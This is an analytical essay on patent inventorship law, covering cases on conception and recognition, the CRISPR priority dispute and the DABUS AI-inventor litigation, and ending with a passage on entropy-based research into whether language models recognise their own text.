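An inventor can be ignorant of the mechanism, or even wrong about it. AstraZeneca credited the calcium phosphate with stabilizing the drug. On the conceded facts this was a mistake, but no court found that AstraZeneca was actually mistaken. If Creekmore was right, Crestor had a different effective stabilizer and fell outside Teva's patent.

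### Does *Teva* fit with *Heard*?

The cases can now be compared with Heard's, where the court did ask for more:

| Maker | Knew | Did not know | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard | the catalyst worked well | that it contained a different form of alumina | no |
| Moffett | the compound and its proposed use | whether it would work | yes, for conception |
| Astro-Valcour | the ingredients, and that the foam was good | that it had invented anything | yes |
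| Henkel | that one part dissolved faster | the exact rates | yes |
| AstraZeneca | the ingredients, and that the drug was stable | which ingredient stabilized it | yes |

Heard and AstraZeneca each had a product that worked, and neither knew which part made it work. Yet AstraZeneca needed to know less about causes than Heard did, and the breadth of the claims doesn't explain why. The count in *Heard*, as the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals quoted it, covered treating naphtha with a catalyst "comprising platinum on eta alumina". It named the ingredient but not what the ingredient did. Teva's claim was more specific, because it required enough of the crospovidone-type compound to stabilize the drug and ruled out any other effective stabilizer. If the wording of the claim determined how much an inventor had to know about causes, AstraZeneca should have needed to know more than Heard.

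What each maker had missed is a better explanation of the different results. AstraZeneca knew that the tablet contained crospovidone and how much, so it lacked only knowledge of the mechanism. Heard did not know what the product was. But the court in *Heard* also expected Heard to know that the different crystal form caused the improvement, which is hard to square with *Teva*. It could have decided against Heard without that requirement.

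The Columbia enzyme is a harder comparison. By 1986 Goff had sequenced H7, so he had a description of its gene at least as exact as AstraZeneca's list of ingredients. Like AstraZeneca, he lacked knowledge of a property. But Invitrogen's patents defined the enzyme by what it could and could not do, so the lack of RNase H activity was part of the definition. That lack was also a property of the whole product, so the equivalent for AstraZeneca was the tablet's stability, which Creekmore's team had tested.

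Earlier decisions do not give a clear rule on whether an inventor must know of an invention's properties. The district court in *Teva* cited *du Pont v. Phillips* (1988), in which the Federal Circuit said a challenger could rely on plastics its researchers had made earlier, even if they had not known the plastics had the claimed properties. That seems to help Columbia. The district court also cited *Griffin v. Bertina* (2002), which excused ignorance of inherent properties only if they added nothing to the rest of the count and were not material to patentability. That could have hurt AstraZeneca, since the stabilizing effect of crospovidone was arguably Teva's main discovery.

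*Inherency* (2005), a law article, discusses John Kilyk's 1982 proposal that an earlier use should count against a later patent if someone appreciated it, even once, or if it was the consistent result of what the earlier user intended to do with a known product. The second condition would cover AstraZeneca, which made the same tablet repeatedly and on purpose. The article calls the proposal needlessly convoluted and says it doesn't fully describe the more recent cases. In *Teva*, the Federal Circuit said it did not need to decide when an unknown property counts, because AstraZeneca had conceded infringement and so nobody disputed that the tablet had the claimed properties.

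## Inventions not conceived until an experiment succeeds

AstraZeneca's team could list the ingredients of its tablet before anyone tested how long the tablet would last. Many researchers start with much less, such as a hunch that a certain chemical might kill insects. Under the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, US courts sometimes hold that such a researcher conceived the invention only when the test worked.

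The rule that some inventions are not conceived until an experiment succeeds hurts inventors who plan early but finish late. They have no earlier conception to prove, so the first party with a successful experiment wins priority.

*The Doctrine of Simultaneous Conception and Reduction to Practice* (Asher, 2003) traces the doctrine to Professor Robinson's 1890 treatise. Robinson accepted that many inventors have a complete idea before they build anything. But he thought an experimenter only "conjectures" that a substance will serve some purpose, tries it, and finds that it does. He concluded that the inventor has no conception of the invention until the experiment succeeds, and thought this was true of nearly all inventions that come from experiments.

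The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals adopted the idea fifty years later in *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), a dispute over who had first used two known compounds as insecticides. Nobody could predict from a compound's structure whether it would kill insects. Insects also differ widely in what poisons them, and how to apply a poison depends on the insect and where it lives. According to Asher, the court dated conception to the day tests showed that the insecticide was toxic to mosquito larvae. In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), Judge Mayer emphasized another weakness in the early suggestions. For one of the compounds, neither party had thought about which insects it might kill or how to apply it.

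So *Smith* could stand for either of two rules. One is that no chemist can conceive of an insecticide before testing it, however detailed the plan, because the field is too unpredictable. The other is that only the gaps in the plan prevented conception, so a chemist who had written down the insect, the dose and the method of spraying could have conceived of the insecticide without a test.

The same court later considered how much work remained. In *Alpert v. Slatin* (1962), a dispute over making titanium metal by electrolysis, Alpert's early evidence was a theoretical argument for trying certain titanium salts. Difficulties followed at every step, and the court held that Alpert had started with a mere hope. In *Rey-Bellet v. Engelhardt* (1974), Engelhardt had made a compound structurally very similar to a known antidepressant but had not tested it in people. Engelhardt won because those tests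 needed only routine skill.

The court did not apply the doctrine in disputes over derivation, where one party accuses the other of having got the invention from them. In *Applegate v. Scherer* (1964), Scherer had written to Applegate asking for tests of a chemical against sea lampreys. Applegate argued that there had been no invention to take from Scherer before the tests succeeded. The court answered that *Smith* and *Alpert* had not been derivation disputes, and it drew the same distinction in *MacMillan v. Moffett*, the antiperspirant case. Asher complains that the court never addressed the logic of Applegate's argument. But the court did avoid a bad result, since otherwise anyone asked to test a compound could claim the invention by reporting that it worked.

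### A plan to find a gene

*Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) was about the gene for erythropoietin, a protein that increases red blood cell production and is useful against anemia. One side claimed to have conceived the gene when it had only a strategy for finding it. The Federal Circuit treated a gene as a complicated chemical compound, so an inventor had to know its structure to have conceived it. That side knew what the gene did but not its sequence, and others had tried the suggested strategy and failed. The court held that nobody conceived the gene until someone isolated it.

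The searchers did not know the identity of what they would find. Even an excellent search plan may not describe its result. Someone who tells a program to look for a drug against a particular enzyme, for example, does not yet have molecule 612 in mind.

In *Fiers v. Revel* (1993), the court applied the same rule to the gene for an interferon, a protein that helps the body resist viruses. The scientists who claimed early dates did not know the gene's structure, and it made no difference whether isolating the gene would be routine. Asher thinks this contradicts *Rey-Bellet*, but in that case Engelhardt already had the compound and lacked only proof of its use. Routine work can confirm an idea someone already has, but nobody has a gene's sequence in mind until someone reads it.

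*Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001) is harder to explain this way. Hitzeman had a specific plan to have yeast produce a known protein, the S-protein, which would then assemble into particles. But yeast had never assembled such particles, and Hitzeman had chosen to claim the particles. The Federal Circuit held that a "bare hope" of this result was not conception. Judge Reyna's opinion in *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025) explains that the *Hitzeman* court had asked whether a skilled person could reasonably have predicted the result.

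The wording of a claim can therefore affect when a scientist is considered to have had an idea. Judge Clevenger's opinion in *Mycogen Plant Science, Inc. v. Monsanto Company* (2001) concerned patents on redesigning a bacterial gene so that plants would make more of an insect-killing protein. One claim described a gene "to be more highly expressed in plants", so the court thought it plausible that nobody had conceived the method until plants did make more of the protein. It approved telling the jury about the doctrine, which it called "somewhat rare but certainly not unknown". If the claim had covered only the changes to the gene, the scientists' thoughts would have been the same, but the argument for dating conception to the successful experiment would have been weaker.

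In *Estee Lauder v. L'Oreal* (1997), the Federal Circuit held that when an invention needs testing, reduction to practice requires recognition that the tests were successful. Langer's x-ray photographs were insufficient under the same rule, though the issue there was recognizing what had been made rather than whether it worked.

### The AZT patents

In *Burroughs Wellcome*, the Federal Circuit had to choose between the two readings of *Smith*. After scientists discovered in mid-1984 that HIV causes AIDS, the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began screening compounds against two mouse viruses of the same general type. On October 29, Janet Rideout chose AZT and several other compounds for testing, and AZT worked well against both viruses. By February 6, 1985, the company had drafted a patent application for using AZT to treat people infected with HIV. The draft gave the drug's structure, the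 dosage and instructions for preparing it.

Nobody had yet tried AZT on HIV. The company had just sent a coded sample to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where Hiroaka Mitsuya tested it in mid-February. On February 20, Samuel Broder of the NIH telephoned to say that AZT was active against the virus.

Two makers of generic drugs, Barr and Novopharm, argued that the NIH scientists were co-inventors because the company had only a hope before that call. They offered evidence that the mouse tests were a poor guide to HIV. The court held that this evidence was irrelevant for five of the six patents, because an inventor does not need to know that an idea will work, or even have good reason to expect it to. Barr and Novopharm conceded that a skilled person could have followed the draft, and the doses in it matched those that the Food and Drug Administration eventually approved.

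Mayer distinguished between the general uncertainty of experimental science and uncertainty about what the inventor's idea is. Suppose a doctor plans to treat an infection with 200 milligrams of a known drug twice a day. The doctor may think the chance of success is one in ten, but the plan is specific. If it succeeds unchanged, the doctor had the idea from the start. Suppose instead that the pills fail and the doctor tries an injection, then a related drug, then a combination of the two, which works. The failures are evidence that the original plan did not describe the successful treatment. For AZT, the NIH tests were brief and confirmed what was already in the draft.

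The court sent the case back on the sixth patent, which covered using AZT to raise the number of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Burroughs Wellcome argued that anyone who planned to stop the virus would have expected the cells to recover. But an earlier drug, suramin, had apparently not restored patients' T-cells even when it showed some activity against the virus, and Broder testified that nobody had known whether recovery was possible. The company's scientists might therefore have conceived of treating HIV without conceiving of this effect. This differs from the situation of Moffett, who did not have to know a compound's unexpected properties but was not claiming one of them as a separate invention.

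Judge Lourie dissented on this patent, comparing the result to treating "take aspirin for pain" and "use aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism" as two inventions. Lourie also rejected the majority's use of later experiments as evidence, arguing that an idea that does not work is still an idea and that success in June cannot prove someone had the idea in March. The last point is right, but later changes can still be useful evidence. If a notebook from March describes one design and the working device in June has another, the difference shows what the March idea left out.

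### CRISPR in cells with a nucleus

The largest recent dispute about the doctrine concerns CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing system adapted from the immune defenses of bacteria. Its Cas9 protein cuts DNA where it matches an RNA guide. In nature the guide is two RNA molecules. A group that included Jennifer Doudna and Martin Jinek at the University of California, and Emmanuelle Charpentier, joined them into one and used the system to cut DNA in a test tube. The interference was over who first invented a single-guide system that worked in eukaryotic cells, the cells with a nucleus that make up animals and plants.

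On March 1, 2012, Jinek described the system in a notebook, along with experiments to try it in mammalian cells. The group announced its single guide in June. Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute learned of it on June 26, directed a test on mouse cells on July 20, and submitted successful results to the journal *Science* on October 5. The patent board used October 5 as Broad's date, so the California group needed to prove that it had conceived the invention earlier. Its own tests that year, as Reyna recounts them, went less smoothly:

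| Date in 2012 | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 8–9 | one zebrafish embryo in about 30 had no eyes, as expected from editing | "we shouldn't be overexcited now" |
| August 9–10 | apparent editing in human cells | "very exciting" |
| September 14 | no editing in human cells | repeat the August experiment with one modification |
| October 10–11 | no editing in human cells | "disappointing"; consider other guide designs |
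| October 29 | editing in human cells | a student soon repeated it |

At the end of August, a slide about the fish experiments included a warning that the mutants might have had another cause. When the board first ruled for Broad, in February 2022, it did not accept the August fish test as a reduction to practice. The law firm Akin Gump explains in *PTAB Awards Priority for CRISPR-Cas9 Systems in Eukaryotic Cells to Broad Institute* that the board refused to credit arguably successful experiments because the inventors had not noted the success at the time. This is the *Estee Lauder* rule. It seems fair here, because one odd embryo is weak evidence when the people who saw it were unsure of the cause.

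The board also rejected the March conception date, largely because of the group's pessimistic emails. On May 12, 2025, the Federal Circuit vacated that part of the decision. It held that the board had in effect required the scientists to know that their system would work, which is a requirement of reduction to practice, not conception. The board had quoted their doubts without asking whether those doubts led them to substantially change their original idea. It had also ignored evidence that five other laboratories had succeeded by December, which might show that a skilled person could have made the system work by routine methods.

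Doubting that an idea will work is different from lacking a definite idea, though a single exchange of emails can contain evidence of both. Doudna's word "disappointing" shows only that the experiment had gone badly. Her agreement with Jinek that it would be good to test other guide designs is more relevant, because it suggests that they had not settled on a design. Whether they lacked a definite idea also depends on what they changed and whether the change mattered. People can also be confident without having a definite idea, like a scientist who is sure of finding a gene but does not know its sequence. Similarly, if a language model prints a complete proof and adds that it may be wrong, the proof is still complete. If the proof had a gap, a confident comment would not fill it.

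On March 26, 2026, the board ruled for Broad again. This time it addressed the other laboratories, some of which had succeeded quickly while others, including collaborators of the California group, had failed. The law firm Knobbe Martens reports in *One Battle After Another* that the board considered the successful laboratories more capable than ordinary researchers in the field, so their results did not show that the remaining work was routine. The board also found that the California scientists were still substantively modifying their system after their claimed conception dates. Morrison Foerster's *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP* (2026) quotes the board's conclusion that they therefore lacked "a definite and permanent idea of what was necessary". In Judge Katz's *Judgment* (2026), the board refused the group's claims in 14 patent applications.

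In *The Decision on Priority*, the patent lawyer Kevin Noonan (2026) thinks the board has repeated its old mistake. It treated anything that affected whether the system could edit DNA in a eukaryotic cell as part of the conception, so almost any adjustment made before the system worked could count against the inventors. It also thought seven months of diligent work were inconsistent with a complete idea. Zhang's laboratory had recorded its own failures before it learned of the single guide, and every laboratory that succeeded used one. Noonan also asks why Broad's supposedly superior scientists were only a few months faster.

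The seven months are the weakest part of the board's reasoning, because the Federal Circuit had just warned that the amount of testing is not a reliable sign of an incomplete idea. Routine work can take a long time. The modifications are better evidence, because the court had told the board to look for them. Noonan points out that the decision also relies on structural differences between the guide the California group had used in test tubes and the one Broad used in cells. If cells needed a different guide, the March notebook was missing something important. Noonan disputes that premise, saying that Broad and the other successful laboratories used substantially the guide that the California group had invented.

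The California group also argued that Broad had derived the invention from its work. The board rejected this, again because the group had no earlier conception and so no complete invention to pass on. Noonan believes the board was applying the doctrine of simultaneous conception without naming it. If so, Broad won with much the same argument that failed for Applegate in 1964. The board could reply that it found the idea incomplete under the ordinary test, without relying on the doctrine.

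Noonan expected the California group to appeal. In late April 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reported in *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* that related interferences with the companies ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich were still paused and that the disputes could take several more years.

### Objections to the doctrine

Asher wants the courts to abandon the doctrine. She argues that Congress never enacted it, that it places a special burden on biotechnology, and that it seems designed to protect the public from inventions that may not work, which is a job for other agencies. The objection about Congress is not very strong, because judges also wrote the ordinary definition of conception. *Burroughs Wellcome* partly answers the objection about biotechnology by rejecting a separate rule for unpredictable fields. On that reading, a claim to an early conception date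 fails only when the idea was incomplete, which happens more often in biology because biologists can plan experiments without being able to describe the results in advance.

Asher's best argument is that the doctrine favors large companies, which have the staff and equipment to run experiments. In principle, an inventor without a laboratory can instead file a patent application, which counts as constructive reduction to practice. But the California group filed applications in May and October 2012, and neither counted, because the board found that they did not adequately describe a system that worked in eukaryotic cells. The board accepted only the group's January 2013 application, which contained experimental results. If even that group could not get an early date from a filing, a lone inventor without data has little chance.

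One can also object that the doctrine is a legal fiction. Robinson wrote as if a conception suddenly appeared in the inventor's mind when the experiment succeeded, but someone who thinks "this powder will kill mosquito larvae" on Monday and watches it happen on Friday already had the idea on Monday. The objection fails for genes, because a scientist who reads a sequence for the first time acquires a new idea. It is much stronger against *Hitzeman*, where the plan already included yeast, the protein and the particles, and success mainly supplied a reason to believe it. If Hitzeman had not conceived the particles, then "conception" means something closer to justified expectation.

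This also makes *Hitzeman* hard to reconcile with *Burroughs Wellcome*, which had rejected a requirement of reasonable expectation seven years earlier. In the CRISPR appeal, the Federal Circuit tried to do so by saying that Hitzeman had claimed the result of a biological process, while the CRISPR count covered a system that functions in eukaryotic cells. Sherkow (2025), in *A “Bare Hope of A Result”*, calls the distinction hopelessly confusing. One can describe edited DNA as either the result or the function of Cas9 and its guide, and the choice of word doesn't change the scientists' state of mind.

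Sherkow, a law professor, also accuses the court of contradicting its 2018 decision in an earlier CRISPR case, which concluded that in 2012 the California group had no reasonable expectation of success in eukaryotic cells. In 2025 the court left open the possibility that the group had a definite idea of using CRISPR in these cells by routine methods. The two positions are compatible if *Burroughs Wellcome* is right that people can have a definite idea without expecting it to succeed. But they are still hard to reconcile, because it is odd to call the remaining work routine when skilled people had no good reason to expect it to succeed.

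Commentators also dispute whether the success of other laboratories is relevant. Shapiro reports in *Federal Circuit CRISPR Patent Remand Ignites ‘Conception’ Debate* that Noonan defended the court for considering it, since it bears on whether the group's public disclosure was the key to making the technology work. Sherkow replied that if you doubted your invention and others got it to work, "maybe others invented your invention". Noonan and Sherkow are partly answering different questions. Five laboratories succeeding with the same instructions would be good evidence that the instructions were complete. It would be much weaker evidence of whether Jinek, writing in a notebook in March, regarded them as a finished design or as a first thing to try.

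## The claim that a machine recognized its own inventions

The inventor Stephen Thaler claims that a machine recognized two inventions and no person did. Courts in the United States, Britain, Australia, Germany and Switzerland have ruled on his patent applications. The main rulings depended on whether an inventor must be human, so the courts left his claim largely untested.

Thaler's machine is called DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. The two inventions are a food or drink container based on fractal geometry, in which a shape repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and an emergency light that flashes in a fractal sequence to attract attention. Thaler applied for British patents on them in late 2018, and in 2019 he sent the patent office a statement explaining how the inventions came about. The High Court of Justice's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General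 of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) quotes the statement, in which Thaler wrote that DABUS had only general training in the field, that nobody had built it to solve a particular problem, and that "the machine rather than a person identified the novelty and salience" of each invention.

Novelty and salience correspond roughly to novelty and importance, the two things *MacMillan v. Moffett* did not require a human inventor to know. Thaler had a reason to claim more than the law required. In the same statement, he accepted that a person might qualify as an inventor by "identifying the output of a machine as inventive". If he had been the first to notice that the container was an invention, he might have been its inventor, and there would have been no test case. Züst, Ling and colleagues (2025) write in *AI cannot be an inventor* that the applications were mainly meant to provoke a legal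 debate. This is a reason to want evidence beyond Thaler's word, though it doesn't make his claim false.

### How DABUS labels an idea as new

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Beach described the mechanism in detail, based on what Thaler had told the court. Earlier designs combined two kinds of neural network. Randomly disturbing the first network's connections produced a stream of possible ideas. The second network predicted how novel, useful or valuable each idea was, and adjusted the disturbances so that the first kept the best ideas.

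DABUS extends this to many networks, each of which stands for a concept. One learned "money" from the words "money", "currency", "bill" and "capital", while others learned images. During training, people presented basic concepts, and the networks linked into pairs, then threes, then longer chains. DABUS then produced ideas for people to approve or reject. Finally, it ran unsupervised, and random disturbances created new chains.

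The system labelled a chain novel if it differed from the chains it had encountered before. It labelled a chain salient if the chain included a "hot button", a preset concept, such as pleasure, that stood for an important outcome. When a chain was both novel and salient, the system withdrew the disturbances, which preserved the chain as a memory. A "witness" network recorded chains that contained hot buttons and could later report them in words.

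"Novel" therefore meant new to DABUS. Suppose the system had learned about cups and lids but had never linked them. It would call its first lidded cup novel, although people have put lids on cups for centuries, and if the chain also reached "pleasure", it would call the cup salient too. Astro-Valcour made the opposite mistake when it produced a new foam and thought it was old. Hot buttons have a similar limitation, because a list fixed in advance misses any kind of importance that nobody put on it.

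Some evidence suggests that the two inventions were new. Butler (2019), in *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence*, a press release from the University of Surrey, reported that the UK patent office had indicated that both appeared new, inventive and capable of industrial use. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led the team behind the applications, worked at Surrey. But the patent office assessed the two inventions, not DABUS's ability to label ideas as novel. That ability would be impressive if DABUS had labelled only three chains novel and two of them satisfied a patent examiner, but much less so if it had labelled 10,000 and a person had picked out two good ones. Beach's account of the mechanism contains no such figures, and no comparison with ideas already known to be old.

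The best evidence would be a dated report from the witness network, made before Thaler formed a view of the container. It would resemble David Hull's log entry about the second form of ampicillin, which helped Bristol win *Silvestri v. Grant*. Beach explained that the network could produce such reports but did not quote one. Thaler's statement is weaker than an ordinary inventor's testimony because he was describing what something else had recognized.

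### What the courts did with the claim

In April 2020, the USPTO refused to accept DABUS as the inventor of the flashing light. In its decision, the office noted Thaler's assertion that the machine had recognized the invention's novelty and salience, and did not dispute it. According to the law firm CMS's *USPTO finds an invention created by an AI machine is not patentable*, the office took the naming of DABUS at face value and did not argue that AI is only a tool. The patent-law blogger Crouch observed that, on Thaler's account, DABUS met every requirement for an inventor except being human.

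When Thaler appealed, the USPTO still did not challenge his account, so the Federal Circuit treated it as undisputed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). He lost because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The court came closest to the factual question when it discussed the oath in which inventors state that they believe they are the original inventor. In a passage quoted by IPWatchdog (2022), it declined to decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, but said nothing in the record showed that one can. It noted that Thaler had submitted the required statements himself, supposedly on behalf of DABUS. The oath concerns belief about authorship, so the court's discussion of it did not address whether DABUS could tell that a container was new.

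In December 2023, the UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler. Lord Kitchin wrote that whether DABUS had created the inventions had "never been investigated", because the patent office had no power to question Thaler's factual assertions and the courts had assumed they were true.

Beach had ruled for Thaler in Australia, reasoning that an "inventor", like a "computer" or a "dishwasher", can be a thing as well as a person. He accepted the description of DABUS only "for present purposes", called the system semi-autonomous, and did not comment on Thaler's view that it perceives and thinks like a person. In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed his decision. The patent commissioner had also complained that Beach's factual findings went beyond the evidence, but the judges did not need to decide that point because she had already won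 on the meaning of "inventor". They added that nobody had explored whether the container had a human inventor.

South Africa's patent office is the only one to have recognized DABUS as an inventor, according to *Who can be an inventor?*, an article from the Swiss university USI. *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), a post on the intellectual-property blog The IPKat, says people made too much of the South African patent grant.

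Two days after the UK Supreme Court ruled, Thaler filed a new form for a related application and named himself as the inventor. A British judge had already written in 2020, in a passage quoted in Slaughter and May's *AI and the fight for inventorship*, that it would not be improper to argue that the owner of such a machine is the inventor. Thaler's lawyers now suggested several ways a person might qualify, including being the first person to appreciate an AI system's output, "even if that had already been identified by the AI".

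However, Thaler had attached almost the same statement as before, including the sentence about novelty and salience. In September 2025 the High Court judge, Michael Tappin, held that this made the form "obviously defective", because Thaler named himself while describing DABUS as the inventor. Tappin added that, "if it matters", it was DABUS that had recognized its product as an invention.

Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court had reached the opposite result two months earlier. It explained in its press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), that a person qualifies as an inventor by contributing substantially to the AI process, recognizing the outcome as a patentable invention and applying for a patent. It ordered the Swiss patent office to resume its examination with Thaler as the inventor. Züst and colleagues report that the court thought current AI systems could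 not identify technical problems and solve them without human help. The court found that Thaler had trained DABUS, supplied its data and judged that the result was patentable.

The British judge, Tappin, relied on what Thaler had written and assumed that DABUS had recognized the invention, while a Swiss court credited Thaler with recognizing it. They could both be right, because a person can recognize something that a machine has already flagged. The difference did not come from any new experiment on DABUS. Thaler's wording was also decisive in Germany. According to the High Court's summary of a 2024 decision, Germany's Federal Supreme Court would accept Thaler as the inventor if he stated that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, but not if he stated that DABUS had created it.

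### Two routes to a human inventor

If a machine can't be an inventor, anyone who wants a patent on its output has to identify a person who qualifies as the inventor. Jeffrey Wu examines two proposals in *Bridging the AI Inventorship Gap* (2023), a note in the *Fordham Law Review*. One relies on the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, under which a person who tests the output might conceive the invention when the test succeeds. The other treats the first person to recognize and appreciate the output as the inventor. Wu argues that neither doctrine readily applies, which leaves an "inventorship gap". He wants Congress to make the user of the AI system the legal inventor, borrowing from copyright's work-for-hire rule, which treats an employer as the author of an employee's work.

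The older cases support Wu's doubts about the first route, at least when the output is complete. Suppose a model prints the structure of molecule 612, a way to make it, the disease it treats and the dose, and a chemist then tests it and finds that it works. Under *Burroughs Wellcome*, the test merely confirms an idea that was already definite, as the NIH's tests did for AZT. The chemist has a better case if the model prints only the structure and the chemist discovers what the compound does. The invention would then be the use, which nobody could have conceived from the printout alone.

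The problem with the second route is that courts developed the recognition requirement for people who had also made the thing. Silvestri and Johnson had developed the process that produced the new ampicillin, so they only had to recognize what they had made. In *Solvay v. Honeywell*, Honeywell fully understood the Russian engineers' process but still was not its inventor. That case doesn't quite settle the matter, because the court was worried about people taking credit for other inventors' ideas, and when a machine produces an idea, there may be no other inventor to protect.

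The legal scholar Burk raises a different objection in *Causation and Conception in American Inventorship*, which calls the idea of a machine inventor "bizarre and counterproductive". He points out that causation has almost no bearing on who counts as an inventor under US law. This weakens Thaler's case, because the best-supported fact about DABUS is that it produced the designs. Heard produced a catalyst with eta-alumina and got no credit for it. If causing a thing to exist doesn't make a person its inventor, it is hard to see why it should make a machine one.

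Blaszczyk's *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors* argues on broader grounds that the courts were right. In his view, patent law does not let a court attribute a "constructive" conception to something without a mind. He also describes patents as a bargain between an individual and society, made for human benefit. He criticizes Thaler's larger ambitions for DABUS, which Thaler has called sentient and "a new species".

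These are good reasons not to grant patents to machines, but they don't show that DABUS lacked information about novelty. A system could be excellent at telling new designs from old ones and still have no mind and no use for a patent. Abbott argued in the press release that the AI had "functionally fulfilled the conceptual act" of inventing. This claim is about what the system does, so it depends on the evidence that the courts never had to examine.

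### The Patent Office's two notices

The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024) discussed people who recognize an AI system's output. It started from the recognition cases, including *Heard*, *Silvestri* and *Invitrogen*, and concluded that at least one inventor must recognize and appreciate the invention, though not every joint inventor has to. Since only people can be inventors, a machine's recognition could not meet this requirement.

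A person had to recognize the invention, but recognition alone was not enough. Under a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about joint inventors, the person also had to contribute significantly to the invention. The office applied this test even to one person working alone with AI. Citing *Solvay*, it said that someone who "merely recognizes and appreciates" AI output was "not necessarily an inventor", particularly if the output's properties and usefulness would be apparent to an ordinary specialist. Owning or overseeing the system, or giving it a problem to solve, was also not enough, but a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution might count.

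A successful experiment on the output might also make a person an inventor. The office's example was *Dana-Farber v. Ono*, in which a scientist found protein sequences with an automated search tool, then ran experiments to see which tumors produced the protein. The court held that this work was enough to make the scientist a joint inventor.

On November 28, 2025, under a new director, the USPTO withdrew its earlier guidance in full. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment and databases, even though they may "generate ideas". The *Pannu* test now applies only when more than one person is involved. When one person works with AI, the office applies the traditional test of whether that person conceived the invention, including every element of the claim.

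The new notice does not mention people who merely recognize AI output, and it can be read as either including or excluding them as inventors. A chemist who fully understands the printout about molecule 612 knows every element of the invention. The office also quotes an old Supreme Court decision in which the Court said it makes no difference whether an inventor gets information from books or from conversation. Understanding the output could therefore be enough. But conception is the *formation* of an idea in the inventor's mind, and someone who reads a finished idea has arguably received it rather than formed it.

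Lawyers have not treated the change as a new rule. Rich and Borella (2025) describe it as a change of emphasis, in which the case law stays the same but examiners are to apply it more flexibly and grant more patents. Masanka (2026), in *The Human Element*, still thinks that a person must contribute significantly to the conception, and warns that relying too heavily on AI may leave an invention with no inventor. The notice gives some support to this stricter view. It keeps the rule that the inventor of a new plant must have helped create it as well as appreciated that it is unique, and applies this rule to plants developed with AI. Plant patents have their own statute, but it would be odd if recognition alone were enough to make someone the inventor of a molecule but not of a plant.

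Someone who has only recognized an output probably has a better chance with an examiner than before, because the office presumes that the inventors are correctly named and no longer asks whether a lone user made a significant contribution. A court could still disagree, since these notices are only guidance for examiners on how to apply the law.

The notice also conflates the question of who conceived an invention with the question of who may be named on the patent. *Thaler* rules out naming a machine, but it doesn't rule out a machine supplying part of the conception. The office had acknowledged in 2024 that AI systems may do things that would amount to inventing if a person did them. If a model supplies the decisive part of an idea, the person's own conception may be incomplete. A court could then hold the patent invalid, and the owner could not fix it by adding the model as an inventor.

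### When a novelty score would count as recognition

In Beach's description of DABUS, the novelty label affects which ideas the system keeps, which may not be true of a score read by a probe. Researchers could test this by giving an old chain a false "novel" label and seeing whether DABUS keeps it.

The label would also have to track what is new in the world. To test this, researchers could collect 100 designs from old patents that the system had never encountered, and 100 for which professional searchers could find no earlier match. All 200 would be unfamiliar to the system, so a score that measured only unfamiliarity would have an AUROC of about 0.5. A much higher result would suggest that the system had some information about what other people had already made. The two groups would need to be similar in style and subject, or the score might just reflect old-fashioned materials and vocabulary.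 A system with access to a patent database might do well by searching it, which is also how human inventors usually find out whether an idea is new.

Even a score that passed this test might be right about a particular design for the wrong reason. In *Invitrogen*, the Federal Circuit asked for a connection between the physical result and the inventor's belief. Researchers could look for a similar connection for the container by replacing its fractal wall with an ordinary one and changing nothing else. If the fractal wall is what makes the container new, the score should fall.

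## What models report about their own output

Justice Beach quoted no report from DABUS, so nobody could check Thaler's account against one. Language models are much easier to question. Researchers have mainly asked them about authorship (whether they wrote a text) and correctness (whether it is right), two of the five things a maker can know.

### Recognizing its own text

Developers usually train a base model to predict text by other writers, then post-train it to reply as an assistant. Tracking who wrote each part of the text is of little use to a base model, but it might help a post-trained model, because that model's own words become part of the text it has to continue.

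Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of such recognition without asking the models anything. They measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability the model gives to each possible token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that is sure of the next token has an entropy of 0, and one that is torn equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. Post-trained models had three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, which is like choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens.

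Chat replies may be more predictable than web pages, so to control for this, five models answered the same 20 questions and each then read all the answers. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. If one model had only written plainer prose, all five would have been most certain when reading that model's answers.

The advantage was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. Base models did not show it. In OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training, the advantage first appeared after training on example replies, and only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Training on preferences between replies extended it to text elsewhere. This is surprising because neither stage requires a model to train on its own replies.

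The researchers could read several signals from Llama's hidden states, including its uncertainty about the next token and its surprise at the last one, which is high when that token had a low probability. Pushing the hidden states along the uncertainty signal, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. Pushing them along the surprise signal changed the entropy by roughly the intended amount. Llama's hidden states therefore contained a readable record of its uncertainty, but that record had almost no effect on its output.

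To measure the effect of surprise, they also added single tokens to a text and fitted a line to the change in entropy:

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

Here S is the surprise of the added token and H is the entropy before it, which is the expected surprise. When S equals H, only β remains. β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in chats, so in the assistant's role the model became more certain even after a token of expected surprise.

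"Recognition" is too strong a word for this. A text with few surprises is one that the model would probably have written, but not necessarily one that it did write. Text the model has memorized from other authors also has low entropy.

### When someone else writes the opening

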